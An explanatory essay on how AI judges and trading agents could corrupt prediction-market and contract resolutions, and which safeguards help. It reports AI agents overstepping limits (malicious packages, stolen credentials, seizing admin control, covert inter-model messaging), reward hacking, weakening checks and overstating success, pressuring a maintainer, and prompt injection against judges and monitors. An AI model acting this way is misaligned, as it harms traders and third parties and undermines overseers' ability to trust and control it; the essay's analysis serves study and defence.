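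Evidence on whether models favor their own work is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that of 20 models, eight favored their own output, nine marked it down and three did neither. Part of the disagreement may come from how bias is measured, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can confuse bias with real differences in quality. Favoritism would matter most in agent contracts, where the evaluator might be judging work by a copy of itself.

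A more direct danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the material it reads. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested this on models preparing compliance documents. The attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and 10.7% of the time against the newer Claude Sonnet 5. These models weren't acting as judges, so the rates may not apply to judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that changing a judge's prompt template alone can change its resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points.

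GenLayer's *Prompt Injection* advises developers to restrict what users can submit and what the model can answer, and to have a person review critical decisions. Developers can easily limit the answer to Yes, No or "too early", but the input is harder to restrict because a judge has to read evidence that the parties or others with a stake in the outcome may have written.

Even genuine evidence can mislead a judge if one side chooses it. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes having a model decide from evidence that traders submit, with payments designed so that traders nearly always do best by submitting all of it. Skilled argument can also mislead. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) explains that a good judge has to be open to persuasion without simply siding with the better advocate. It cites earlier research that found models easier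 to persuade on subjective questions, which are also the most likely to cause disputes.

### Which routes does an AI judge close?

Whether AI judges are harder to capture depends on how much of the old system remains around the model. The table assumes Hall's design, which has one named model and no vote afterwards.

| Route to influence | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Buying tokens or votes | Closed, unless a token vote can overrule the model |
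| Judges with bets of their own | Closed for the model, but not for whoever runs it |
| Late clarifications by the platform | Closed if the prompt can't change; the original wording matters more |
| Choosing the judge | Moves to whoever selects the model and its version |
| Arguing with the judge | Moves to the evidence and arguments the model reads |
| Tampering with a source | Still open, with planted instructions as an added danger |

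Closing the first two routes would improve on UMA. Anyone who wants to exploit the choice of model or prompt usually has to act before trading opens, when other traders can still decline to trade, whereas a UMA token holder can wait for a dispute before deciding whether it is worth influencing.

The evidence can be tampered with until the ruling. A model told to rely on the Paris thermometer would have accepted the false reading, just as an honest voter would. Locking the prompt in advance also prevents anyone from clarifying what the question meant if events take an unexpected turn.

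Hall wants the industry to settle on a few well-tested combinations of model and prompt, so that traders can compare markets easily. Testing would probably remove many errors. But a weakness that testing missed would affect every market that used that combination, and someone who found it could bet on many of those markets before anyone else noticed.

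## Would an AI agent try to influence its judge, and could it?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an AI agent swaying a dispute vote or an evaluator's ruling. As far as anyone knows, the traders and voters accused of manipulating Polymarket's outcomes were human. That is only weak evidence that agents haven't tried, because neither a blockchain address nor a Discord account shows whether a person or a program controls it. An agent arguing for its own side in a dispute would look much like any other trader.

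The nearest known case involves software rather than bets. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected it. According to Willison (2026), the agent's account replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. The post accused him of "gatekeeping". In AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

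Shambaugh was in effect the judge of the agent's work, and the post pressured him after he had ruled, much as losing bettors pressured the reporter Emanuel Fabian. But it isn't clear how much the agent did by itself. Shambaugh didn't know who owned it. 404 Media calls it an "alleged" AI agent and points out that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI. Someone may have told the agent to write the post, or written it themselves.

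Whether a trading agent would do something similar depends on its motive, its ability and its access to the judge. There is far more evidence about motive than about access.

### What would the agent gain?

Suppose an agent holds 1,000 Yes shares in a disputed market, and each share pays $1 if the market resolves Yes. Raising the chance of a Yes ruling by ten percentage points is then worth $100 to the agent on average, regardless of what really happened.

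An agent that only makes forecasts and holds no shares can also have a motive to influence the ruling, because the easiest way to score its forecasts is to compare them with the market's resolution. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. An agent that forecast a 90% chance of Yes scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the market resolves Yes and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it resolves No. It does better with a Yes ruling even if that ruling is false.

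"Forecast correctly" is therefore a safer goal than "make this market pay out" only if the agent cares about the facts themselves, or if whoever scores it uses a record the agent can't influence. Both agents also have honest alternatives to influencing the ruling, since the forecaster can revise its forecast when the news changes and the trader can sell its shares. Selling becomes less appealing late in a dispute, when shares on the losing side may fetch only a few cents, so that is when influencing the ruling would look most attractive to the trader.

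Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) studied a general form of this problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent by giving it a numerical reward, which it learns to increase through its actions. The paper distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task people want done, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. Reward tampering occurs when the agent inappropriately influences the process that produces the observed reward, so that the reward no longer tracks the task.

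In the running example, an agent pushes objects into a goal area, earning one point for each diamond and losing one for each rock. With three rocks and one diamond, the best score without tampering is 1, from moving only the diamond. If the agent could rewrite the scoring program so that each rock also earned a point, it could push in everything and score 4.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, as in this example, from tampering with the information that function receives. They don't count "gaming" as tampering, because the agent exploits a badly designed reward without interfering with the process that produces it. "Reward hacking" is a broader term for getting a high reward in an unintended way. The table gives a rough counterpart for each in the markets and contracts described so far.

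| Behaviour | What the agent influences | Counterpart in a market or contract |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Nothing in the reward process; it exploits a flaw in the measure | Betting on a flaw in the wording of an Augur market |
| Reward function tampering | The program that calculates the reward, or the feedback that trains it | Swaying UMA's voters or an evaluator |
| Input tampering | The information the program receives | Altering a weather station's readings |

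Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. An agent can therefore have an instrumental goal to cheat without being told to. They analyse such goals with diagrams of cause and effect. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path from the agent's actions to its reward. For a trader on Polymarket, one such path runs from a message on Discord to the votes, then to the ruling and the payout. Everitt and colleagues stress that the diagrams can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that an agent has one. If voters ignore the Discord messages, for example, the trader gains nothing by writing them, even though the path is in the diagram.

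The theory fits a trading agent imperfectly. Developers don't usually train language models on Polymarket payouts, and a model may have finished training long before it starts to trade. Also, if the owner wants money and doesn't care how the agent makes it, an agent that sways a vote has done what the owner wanted, at the other traders' expense. Only experiments and incidents can show whether models respond to the incentive the theory identifies.

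### Do models cheat when someone scores them?

Anthropic reported an early example of reward tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). Its researchers trained a model on tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. In a small share of later trials, the model altered the code that calculated its reward, without having been trained to do so. The researchers had designed the setting to elicit such behaviour, so the result shows that tampering is possible but not how likely it is.

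In November 2025 Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the model also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Trading and negotiating contracts are complex tasks, so an agent's good behaviour in conversation would be poor evidence of how it behaves when money is at stake.

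In more recent tests, cheating was common but varied widely between models and tasks. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tools and counted how often they exploited a flaw instead of doing the work. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But Rogero reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of programming tasks. A low rate on one test therefore seems to be weak evidence of how a similar model will behave on another.

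Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. In a 2025 METR test, a model cheated 80% of the time, whether or not METR added "Please do not cheat" to the original instructions. When METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, it cheated 95% of the time. Newer models may follow such requests better, but an owner who tells a trading agent to play fair still can't assume that it will.

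*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on programming problems in a setting where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, and tried more specialised methods when simple ones failed. Gui argues that this is a shortcut the models learned in training environments that did leak answers, not a sign of intelligence. If so, the habit might not carry over to markets, where there is usually no answer key to find. But the concentration on hard problems is worrying, because a trader whose bet is about to fail also has few honest ways to succeed.

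These models were looking for an answer, not trying to influence a judge, but a few results come closer to that. Thaman saw OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero try to change a task's constraints to succeed, which is more like getting a market's rules rewritten. Rogero also describes a study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research that gave the model o3 different beliefs about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as training went on. Pleasing a grader isn't the same as corrupting it, and UMA's voters also try to match whatever the final ruling will be. But a model that pays this much attention to its grader might notice when the grader can be influenced.

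Good behaviour can also be hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put models in small text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Without any special training, leading models often earned a high visible reward while failing on the hidden measure. Further reinforcement learning, tried on small models, didn't fix the failures, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they had found the safe one. In one world the leading models seemed to behave safely, but only because they had misunderstood their surroundings. Similarly, an agent that leaves its judge alone may not have noticed that it could influence the judge.

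Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites one study that found they generally do, except among GPT models, and another that found the same, except among Claude models. A third study Rogero cites found the opposite.

### Agents that went beyond their task

In the tests above, the models tried to exploit environments that researchers had built. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations. An evaluation partner had asked the models to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The models were told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

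Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real, and the model kept attacking until that evidence was unambiguous.

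Anthropic calls the two underlying problems recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence to justify continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight or hide what had happened. None of the models tried to influence whoever would assess its performance, so the incidents are weak evidence that an agent would try to corrupt a vote.

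Biased reasoning may be the more relevant finding. Disputed markets are full of ambiguous evidence, and an agent holding Yes shares might read a word like "permanent" in whichever way protected its bet. It could then argue for a false answer without planning to deceive, as human traders also do. Anthropic also mentions a business test in which Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing after earlier calling the practice unethical. That resembles market manipulation more closely than the break-ins do, because the model would profit at other people's expense.

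In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% figure implies about real-world behavior.

In October 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour closer to influencing a judge. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about the work it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that OpenAI saw high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the request without checking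 back.

A user who relies on an agent's own account to decide whether it did the job is judging that agent, so a misleading account directly influences the verdict. An agent paid through ERC-8183 could mislead an evaluator who relied on its description of the work in the same way. But these reports give no rates or examples, and the model may have written some inaccurate summaries carelessly and others deliberately. OpenAI also caught the problem before release.

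Agents behave similarly in ordinary use. According to Rogero, the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions and found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. These agents were influencing, or trying to influence, the people and programs that checked them. Nobody has shown that an agent would try to influence a stranger's vote, which takes more planning than writing a flattering report.

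### Could an agent win the argument?

An agent with a motive could try to persuade the voters. Researchers have repeatedly found that language models can write arguments roughly as persuasive as those written by people, and an agent could keep answering objections throughout the debate period.

But persuading people is harder in a public debate than in a private conversation, because a voter on Discord reads replies from the other side, can check the market's rules and has a reason to stay with the majority.

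Even if an agent's arguments could move a fifth of all votes to its side, which is a generous assumption, Yes would still have lost the dispute over Zelensky's suit, where it had only about 6% of the vote. Persuasion would matter more in a close dispute, or if it swayed one large holder whom others follow.

It could matter even more when the judge is a single person or model. Anthropic tested whether its monitors, which use AI to look for dangerous behaviour in records of a model's work, would have caught the incidents. One type missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 wrote that reasoning to fool anyone. A judge that reads an agent's own account of events can therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if the agent isn't trying to mislead it.

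An agent might also affect what traders and voters believe before any debate begins. Polymarket publishes AI-written notes that explain price movements. Columbia Journalism Review found that one note, on a market about a possible agreement between the United States and Iran, cited the *Financial Times* as reporting a deal but linked to a website belonging to a pro-Russian influence network. This looks like an error by Polymarket's software, not an attempt to move the market, but it showed a false report to people with money at stake. *SoK* warns of feedback loops if AI systems write the news, trade on it and then use it to settle markets. An error in the news could then be used as evidence for the ruling.

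### Do agents have money and access?

An agent has a stake in a ruling only if it holds shares or is a party to a contract. Nothing technical prevents an agent from doing either, since a program can control a blockchain wallet. UMA's rules also allow bots to dispute and vote.

Software already spends money, as the x402 payments show. Paying a few cents for a web lookup is very different from trading on Polymarket. But an agent that could both spend money and send email would have most of what it needs to place a bet and then write to a reporter or a platform about it.

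The number of agents that trade is much harder to establish. Polymarket's public records show every trade, but they don't show whether it was made by a language model that reads the news or by a simple bot that follows a fixed formula, and such bots have been around for years. A person may also ask a model for advice and then place the bet by hand. Counting fast or frequent traders would include many simple bots and miss an agent that made one bet a week.

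Counts of registered agents don't show whether those agents have ever bet on anything, and most of the 173,000 that Xiong and colleagues counted had no live service. A better estimate of betting by agents would come from Polymarket or from the companies that supply the models, which can see what the software was doing when it placed a trade.

The opportunity to influence the judge also differs between systems. An agent needs staked tokens to vote at UMA, but only an account to argue on Discord. An agent that is both client and evaluator in an ERC-8183 job doesn't have to persuade or pay anyone.

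### The case for worrying about people instead

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that an agent's influence is limited by its capital, not its intelligence. At UMA, an agent with $500 gets the same number of votes however clever it is. Large token holders are best placed to sway a ruling, and in many disputes some voters already have bets on the outcome. An agent that is good at reading the news might also earn more by forecasting well than by trying to influence rulings, with less risk of losing the account.

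The argument is strong for buying votes and weaker for the other routes. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model needed a phone number to register an email address. To pay for one, it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for online payment processors. When that failed, it found a free email service that didn't require a phone number. In a market dispute, the free routes would include arguing on Discord and asking Polymarket for a clarification. Polymarket's statement on Trump and Xi changed dozens of votes, so a successful request could affect the result more than buying a modest number of tokens.

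The sceptic also argues that a person may be behind whatever an agent does. Law360's *Prediction Market Regulators, Bad Actors In AI Arms Race* reports lawyers' view that would-be bad actors have used AI to try to win large sums on their bets, and that investigators are starting to use it effectively too. If someone tells an agent to protect a bet by any means, that person is the manipulator and is using the agent as a tool. The uncertainty over MJ Rathbun shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether an agent acted on its own or on a person's instructions.

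Many cases would fall in between. An owner might ask only for the highest possible return and never learn that the agent had lobbied the voters. Traders who lost money would be just as badly off whether or not the owner had ordered the lobbying, but the distinction affects deterrence. The threat of a fine or a ban can restrain an owner who knows what the agent is doing, but it does much less when the owner doesn't know.

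### Many agents, one decision

The sceptical case treats each agent as a small, separate trader. That may be wrong if many agents have the same owner or run the same model.

An owner who divides tokens among a thousand agents gains no extra votes, so the capital limit still applies to the total. But a thousand accounts that each post a slightly different argument can look like a broad consensus, and UMA rewards voters for predicting the consensus.

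Agents with different owners can act alike because they run the same model. Suppose 1,000 voters have equal stakes, an answer needs 650 votes to pass, and each voter has a 20% chance of choosing the same false answer. If they decide independently, about 200 will choose it, and the chance that 650 do is practically zero. If they all run one model and always give the same answer as each other, the chance of a false ruling is 20%. A mixed group can also pass a false answer. If 600 voters run the model and the other 400 decide independently, the false answer gets about 680 votes when the model is wrong. If only 500 run the model, it gets about 600, which is too few to pass but enough to block the true answer.

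Real agents wouldn't be identical, since their owners give them different instructions and sources. But the panels of AI judges that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues tested made many of the same mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. UMA's theory relies on "non-colluding participants", and agents like these could meet that condition without being independent.

A shared mistake amounts to capture only if the agents stand to gain from it, as they would if they also traded. Agents that read a market's rules the same way would tend to buy the same shares, giving each its own reason to argue and vote for the same answer. The effect could resemble a conspiracy even if the agents never communicated and had no common owner.

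Agents can also coordinate deliberately. Rogero describes how OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It patched the system, but the models found another way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. Seetharaman reported that OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks. These agents shared a developer and a computer system, so coordinating was far easier for them than it would be for agents run by strangers on Polymarket.

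Markets also put some limits on agents acting alike. If the agents all want Yes shares, someone has to sell to them, and the price rises until the shares are no longer a bargain. Owners' agents may also run the same model but hold opposite sides of a market, which gives each a reason to oppose the other. How much this helps depends on how similar the agents' bets are in practice. Measuring that would require records linking each trade to the model behind it, but Polymarket's public data identify only the wallet.

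## Which safeguards work, and do they still work against AI agents?

One person can run many AI agents, each with its own wallet and Discord account. A limit on what each account may do is therefore weaker than it looks unless somebody checks who owns the accounts. Limits based on money work better, because splitting $1,000 among a hundred agents doesn't increase the total.

### Restricting who can propose

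When UMA let anyone propose an answer to a Polymarket question, many of the wrong proposals came from newcomers who didn't understand the process. Other users encouraged some of these newcomers and then disputed their proposals for profit, according to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025).

*UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed Managed Optimistic Oracle V2, a new version of the contract for Polymarket to manage, and UMA's token holders approved it on 6 August 2025. The new version lets Polymarket decide which addresses may propose an answer in each market. The first list had 37 addresses, each with at least 20 proposals in the previous three months and an accuracy above 95%. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* puts the number at 40, perhaps because staff of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, could also join.

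The list limits only who can propose an answer. Anyone can still challenge a proposal, and anyone who stakes UMA tokens can still vote on disputes.

The early evidence for the list is fairly good. Before it took effect, the 37 addresses had made 96% of proposals, and 99.7% of their proposals were correct, compared with 85.8% of everyone else's. At those rates, 10,000 proposals would include about 86 mistakes, 29 from the 37 addresses and 57 from everyone else. If the 37 had made all 10,000 with the same accuracy, there would have been about 30 mistakes, or 65% fewer.

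UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% in the first month, and disputes by 68%. UMA compared that month with the one before, not with similar markets that had no list. But the fall is close to what the earlier accuracy figures predict, so the list probably caused most of it.

UMA soon decided it needed more proposers to respond quickly in every type of market. In October it cut the minimum record to five proposals in six months, and by November the list had 177 addresses. Five proposals are a weak test of accuracy. If mistakes are independent, someone as inaccurate as the average unlisted proposer would get all five right 46% of the time, but 20 out of 20 only 5% of the time.

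The list also makes the system less open. Polymarket Guide's *Securing the Oracle* calls it the most controversial change in the new contract. Newcomers qualify for the list by making accurate proposals in markets that don't use it, so joining becomes harder as Polymarket applies the list to more markets.

The list might have prevented the Ukrainian minerals dispute, which began with a premature proposal of Yes. But it doesn't affect the voters or clarify unclear rules. By Bloomberg's count, the number of contracts going to a UMA vote nearly tripled in the six months to April 2026, when the list was already in place. Some of that increase may reflect Polymarket's growth.

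An AI agent can join the list like anyone else. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* says the aim is to admit proposers with accurate records, not to restrict proposing to "known or trusted actors". That seems reasonable, because an agent that reads the rules carefully may make fewer mistakes than a human newcomer. But a good record on football scores is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when its owner has a large bet on the answer. The published criteria don't mention bets or prevent one owner from having several addresses on the list.

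The right to dispute is therefore still the main protection against a bad proposal. Agents could strengthen it, since they can check proposals at any hour for very little money. Even an agent with no shares in the market has a reason to risk a $750 bond whenever it is confident enough that the proposal is wrong.

### Choosing a different oracle for each question

Polymarket doesn't send every question to UMA. When a market is about whether a price will go up or down, a data feed can settle it without a vote, as it did with the bitcoin contracts.

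Polymarket has also been building Protocol V2, a new set of contracts for creating markets and paying them out. It is separate from CLOB V2, an upgrade that went live on 28 April 2026 and changed how Polymarket matches orders, not how it decides outcomes. By November, Polymarket had announced support for Protocol V2 in two programming languages, and its data service could return information about V2 markets. This suggests that V2 markets existed or soon would, but Polymarket's changelog gives no date for moving its markets to the new contracts.

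The table separates what was in use by late November 2026 from what was still uncertain.

| Type of question | What decides it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Most events | UMA | In use |
| Cryptocurrency prices, up or down | Chainlink average prices | In use; averages since August |
| The US dollar index and several currency pairs | Prices from Pyth, another data supplier | In use |
| Gold and silver prices over 15 minutes | Chainlink | In use by 30 October |
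| Markets on Protocol V2 | UMA through a new linking contract, and possibly other routes | Software ready; extent of use unclear |
| More subjective questions | Chainlink, by a method not yet chosen | Under exploration |

The source for the gold and silver contracts is *Polymarket launches 15-minute gold, silver contracts via Chainlink data feed* (Bulusu, 2026). The last row comes from Chainlink's *The Mechanics of a Prediction Market Oracle*, where the stated aim is to rely less on voting. Replacing votes would be a much bigger change than adding more prices, because a person or system has to interpret a subjective question. Without a published method, we can't tell whether the new judge would be harder to influence than the old one.

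The "other routes" are a guess based on Polymarket's data service, which distinguishes a proposal on UMA from one on "Polymarket's v2 oracle" but doesn't explain the difference. On its main page about resolution, Polymarket still mentions only UMA and Chainlink and says anyone can propose an answer, so that page may not be fully up to date.

The new linking contract also gives its operators more control. According to OpenZeppelin (2026), an approved party has to settle each request, even when nobody has disputed the answer. If that party never acts, the market can stay open indefinitely. The audit also mentions that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can enter a result directly. This was the only way to rescue markets that a change of settings could leave stuck, a fault the developers then fixed.

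Nechepurenko cautions that the presence of a function in a program's code doesn't show that anyone has used it. Still, a Polymarket official with this power could decide at least some markets without a vote. That could be a useful backstop if UMA failed, but traders would need to know when Polymarket would use it.

A price feed is probably the safeguard that AI agents weaken least. An agent can't change a feed's output through persuasion, and a thousand agents have no more influence over it than one unless they trade enough to move the price. Someone could still tamper with the source, as happened with the Paris thermometer. The main limitation is that feeds can settle only numerical questions, and the worst disputes have been about wording.

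### Letting the company decide

Kalshi's staff decide how its markets resolve, so there is no token vote to buy. Liu and colleagues credit this approach with handling both honest mistakes and manipulation, because a trusted operator can correct either. But this assumes the operator can be trusted. If someone inside the company has an interest in the result, traders cannot appeal to voters outside it.

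People who resolve markets can also have a conflict of interest without betting on them. Polymarket Guide's *What is an Oracle?* describes a Markets Team at Polymarket that creates markets, writes their rules and, on the US platform, resolves them. If a rule is unclear, the people who wrote it then decide what it meant. They may know best what they intended, but they may also be reluctant to admit that a reasonable trader could have read it differently.

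Liu and colleagues' main objection is cost, since staff have to deal with every market. A compromise is to let outsiders propose answers and have the company rule only when somebody objects. Liu and colleagues give Reality.eth, another blockchain oracle, as an example. People dispute only about 1% of proposals on Polymarket, so the company would have far fewer cases to decide.

It's hard to say how well company rulings work, because there is much less public evidence about them. Journalists could compare UMA's votes with Polymarket bets because both are on a blockchain, but nobody outside Kalshi can make the same comparison for its staff. UMA may therefore have more reported conflicts partly because it is easier to investigate. The tests of AI judges on Kalshi's markets don't measure whether Kalshi's rulings are right, since they used those rulings as the correct answers.

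A company that checks its customers' identities, as Kalshi does, has an important advantage against AI agents. Each agent trades through the account of an identifiable person or business, who can be banned or sued. On Discord, a hundred complaints from agents with the same owner could appear to come from a hundred traders, but a company that knows its customers can link the complaints and count them as one customer's.

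### Punishing voters after the payout

A company could also review only the votes that somebody appeals. In the design by Liu and colleagues, anyone who posts a bond can appeal to a reviewer. The reviewer can take the stake behind a false answer to compensate traders, but does not change the payout.

The alternatives to leaving a false payout in place have serious drawbacks. Holding everyone's winnings until the time for appeals had passed would delay payouts in every disputed market because a few rulings might be false. If the system paid at once, recovering the money later would be very hard if the winner was an anonymous wallet or an agent that had already spent it. The system can still take the voters' stake, which stays locked for a time after the vote.

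On paper, the compensation should be large enough, because under the stake requirement, the stake behind a false ruling is worth at least as much as anyone could gain from it. In practice, the token might lose value once people learned that its holders had ruled corruptly. It is also unclear who should get the money. Suppose a trader holds shares in the true answer and sells them for 5 cents each when the vote seems lost. That trader has suffered almost the whole loss, but the buyer holds the shares when the market resolves. Liu and colleagues don't say how to divide the compensation.

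Liu and colleagues compare their design to a court system, in which higher courts hear only a few cases, but they don't name a reviewer. If Polymarket were the reviewer, traders would again have to trust a company in the hardest cases. If it were another token vote, that vote would need a reviewer too. An outside arbitrator would avoid both problems but would probably be slower and more expensive. Since nobody reviews the final reviewer's decisions, people need some other reason to trust them, such as a legal duty or a reputation the reviewer needs to keep.

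An honest reviewer can still weaken the system by making mistakes. If attackers expect it to catch only half of false rulings, their expected loss halves, and each market needs twice as much stake to deter them. Wrongly punishing honest voters could do as much damage. An honest voter who stakes $100,000 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly losing it on each vote would lose $100 per vote on average. In the baseline simulation by Liu and colleagues, a reward pool of about $120, shared among all the voters, was enough for 99% of markets. Even a small rate of wrongful punishment could therefore make those rewards far too low.

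So far, the only evidence for the design is a proof and a simulation that used a 48-hour lock on the stake as a reference. If a market is too large for all the available stake, Liu and colleagues suggest sending it straight to the reviewer. The cases with the most money at risk would then depend on the reviewer alone.

Running many agents wouldn't get around the stake requirement, because the proof uses the group's total gains and losses, however many voters it contains. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues assume that voters who check the evidence learn the right answer, but agents that run the same model might all misread a rule in good faith. The reviewer could then take a large share of the system's stake at once, leaving less to protect the next batch of markets. A lenient reviewer would avoid this, but would also let dishonest voters claim that they had misread the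 rule.

### Could the system keep interested judges out?

The simplest rule would bar people from voting on any market in which they hold shares, just as courts have long expected judges to recuse themselves. A program could enforce this for any address that both votes and bets. The rule would have caught the voters whom *Barron's* found in 36 of 50 markets, if their voting and betting addresses were the same or had a recorded link.

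But a voter could hold the shares at a second address, and the program could not detect that both addresses belonged to the same person. The rule might also make conflicts harder to study, because voters who now bet openly would have a reason to hide their bets. A later investigation might then find fewer conflicts even if just as many existed.

Requiring voters to disclose their bets has the same weakness, though traders would learn something about honest voters. Someone who discloses a large bet on Yes and then argues for Yes on Discord may be right, but other voters can read the argument more sceptically.

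AI agents make both rules easier to evade. An agent can keep track of a dozen wallets, and what it has said from each, more easily than a person can. Separate agents with the same owner can also trade, vote and argue without any visible connection. The owner might not intend to deceive anyone. They could ask one agent to invest and another to earn rewards from voting, and never notice that both were active in the same market.

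Random selection of judges doesn't require anyone to know who has a bet. It makes the judges hard to identify and approach in advance, and someone with a small stake will usually not be chosen. Whether it remains effective when one participant uses many identities depends on how the draw works.

If every address has an equal chance of being drawn as a juror, an owner who adds 100 addresses to a pool of 100 honest jurors gets half the seats on average. Weighting the draw by stake, as Kleros does, removes this advantage, because splitting a stake among 100 addresses doesn't change how many seats the owner gets on average.

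A further rule might limit each juror to one seat per case. Someone with 32% of the stake at a single address could then never hold a majority on a jury of three. But the rule would apply to each address, so someone who spread the same stake over many addresses would hold a majority about 24% of the time, as if the limit didn't exist. Weighting by stake stops people from gaining power by creating identities, but it doesn't reduce the power of someone who already has a large stake.

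To do that, the system has to know who its judges are. It could require jurors to prove their identity to a service that keeps their names private but confirms that each person has registered only once. This would make recusal and random selection much stronger. Jurors would have to trust the service with their data, and some would probably leave. Registration also wouldn't stop jurors from letting an AI agent decide for them, so the same model might still decide several jurors' votes.

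### What happens when everyone knows the judges?

Committees that rule on credit default swaps show how much known identities can help. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a company or country defaults on its debt. Lenders use it as insurance, and others to bet on a default. As with Polymarket, people can disagree about whether the event has happened, for example when a borrower misses a payment but then renegotiates the loan.

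The industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), set up Determinations Committees to decide. Their members are major market participants, such as banks and investment funds, and the committees publish each member's vote by name. An answer needs 80% of the votes, a higher threshold than UMA's, and a question that falls short can go to outside reviewers.

The system still has trouble with conflicts of interest. In his article for a16z crypto, Andrew Hall calls ISDA's 2024 review of it "remarkably candid" about its difficulties, and lists criticisms of opacity, potential conflicts of interest and inconsistent outcomes. Traders make much the same complaints about UMA. Hall mentions no proven case of a member voting to protect its own position, so the comparison shows only that the incentive to do so exists in both systems, without establishing that the same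 misconduct occurs in both.

Like the UMA voter Scout, the committees argue that the firms that trade these contracts understand them best. They are in a stronger position to make that argument because a bank that votes for an absurd answer does so under its own name, in front of clients and regulators, and has to deal with the other members again the following month. It also can't create new banks to fill the remaining seats. A bank that used AI agents to prepare its votes would still be answerable for the result.

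The drawback is that the group of judges is small and exclusive. Outsiders also can't tell from the published names and votes what positions each firm held when it voted, which they would need to know to judge whether a conflict mattered. UMA's records, by contrast, can show an address's bets and votes but not who made them.

### What US law requires of a contract

The Commodity Exchange Act addresses the problem before trading starts by allowing registered exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the rule, which covers Kalshi and Polymarket's US platform. For contracts that pay out in cash, the CFTC's guidance asks exchanges to consider whether the information used to settle them is reliable, publicly available and timely.

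Applied strictly, this standard would rule out some of the weakest markets described earlier. Bets that depend on one poorly protected thermometer or one reporter's account of a missile strike seem readily susceptible to manipulation. A vote in which the voters may hold shares in the outcome would also be hard to defend. However, the word "readily" leaves room for argument, because someone with enough money can corrupt almost any source.

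The rule also depends heavily on the exchange's own judgement. To list a new contract, an exchange can usually just certify to the CFTC that the contract complies, with as little as one business day's notice. With thousands of new markets, the regulator can't examine each one closely before people start to bet. An AI model could help by checking draft rules for a single fragile source or an undefined word. However, the models that Wen and colleagues tested were poor at predicting which markets people would dispute.

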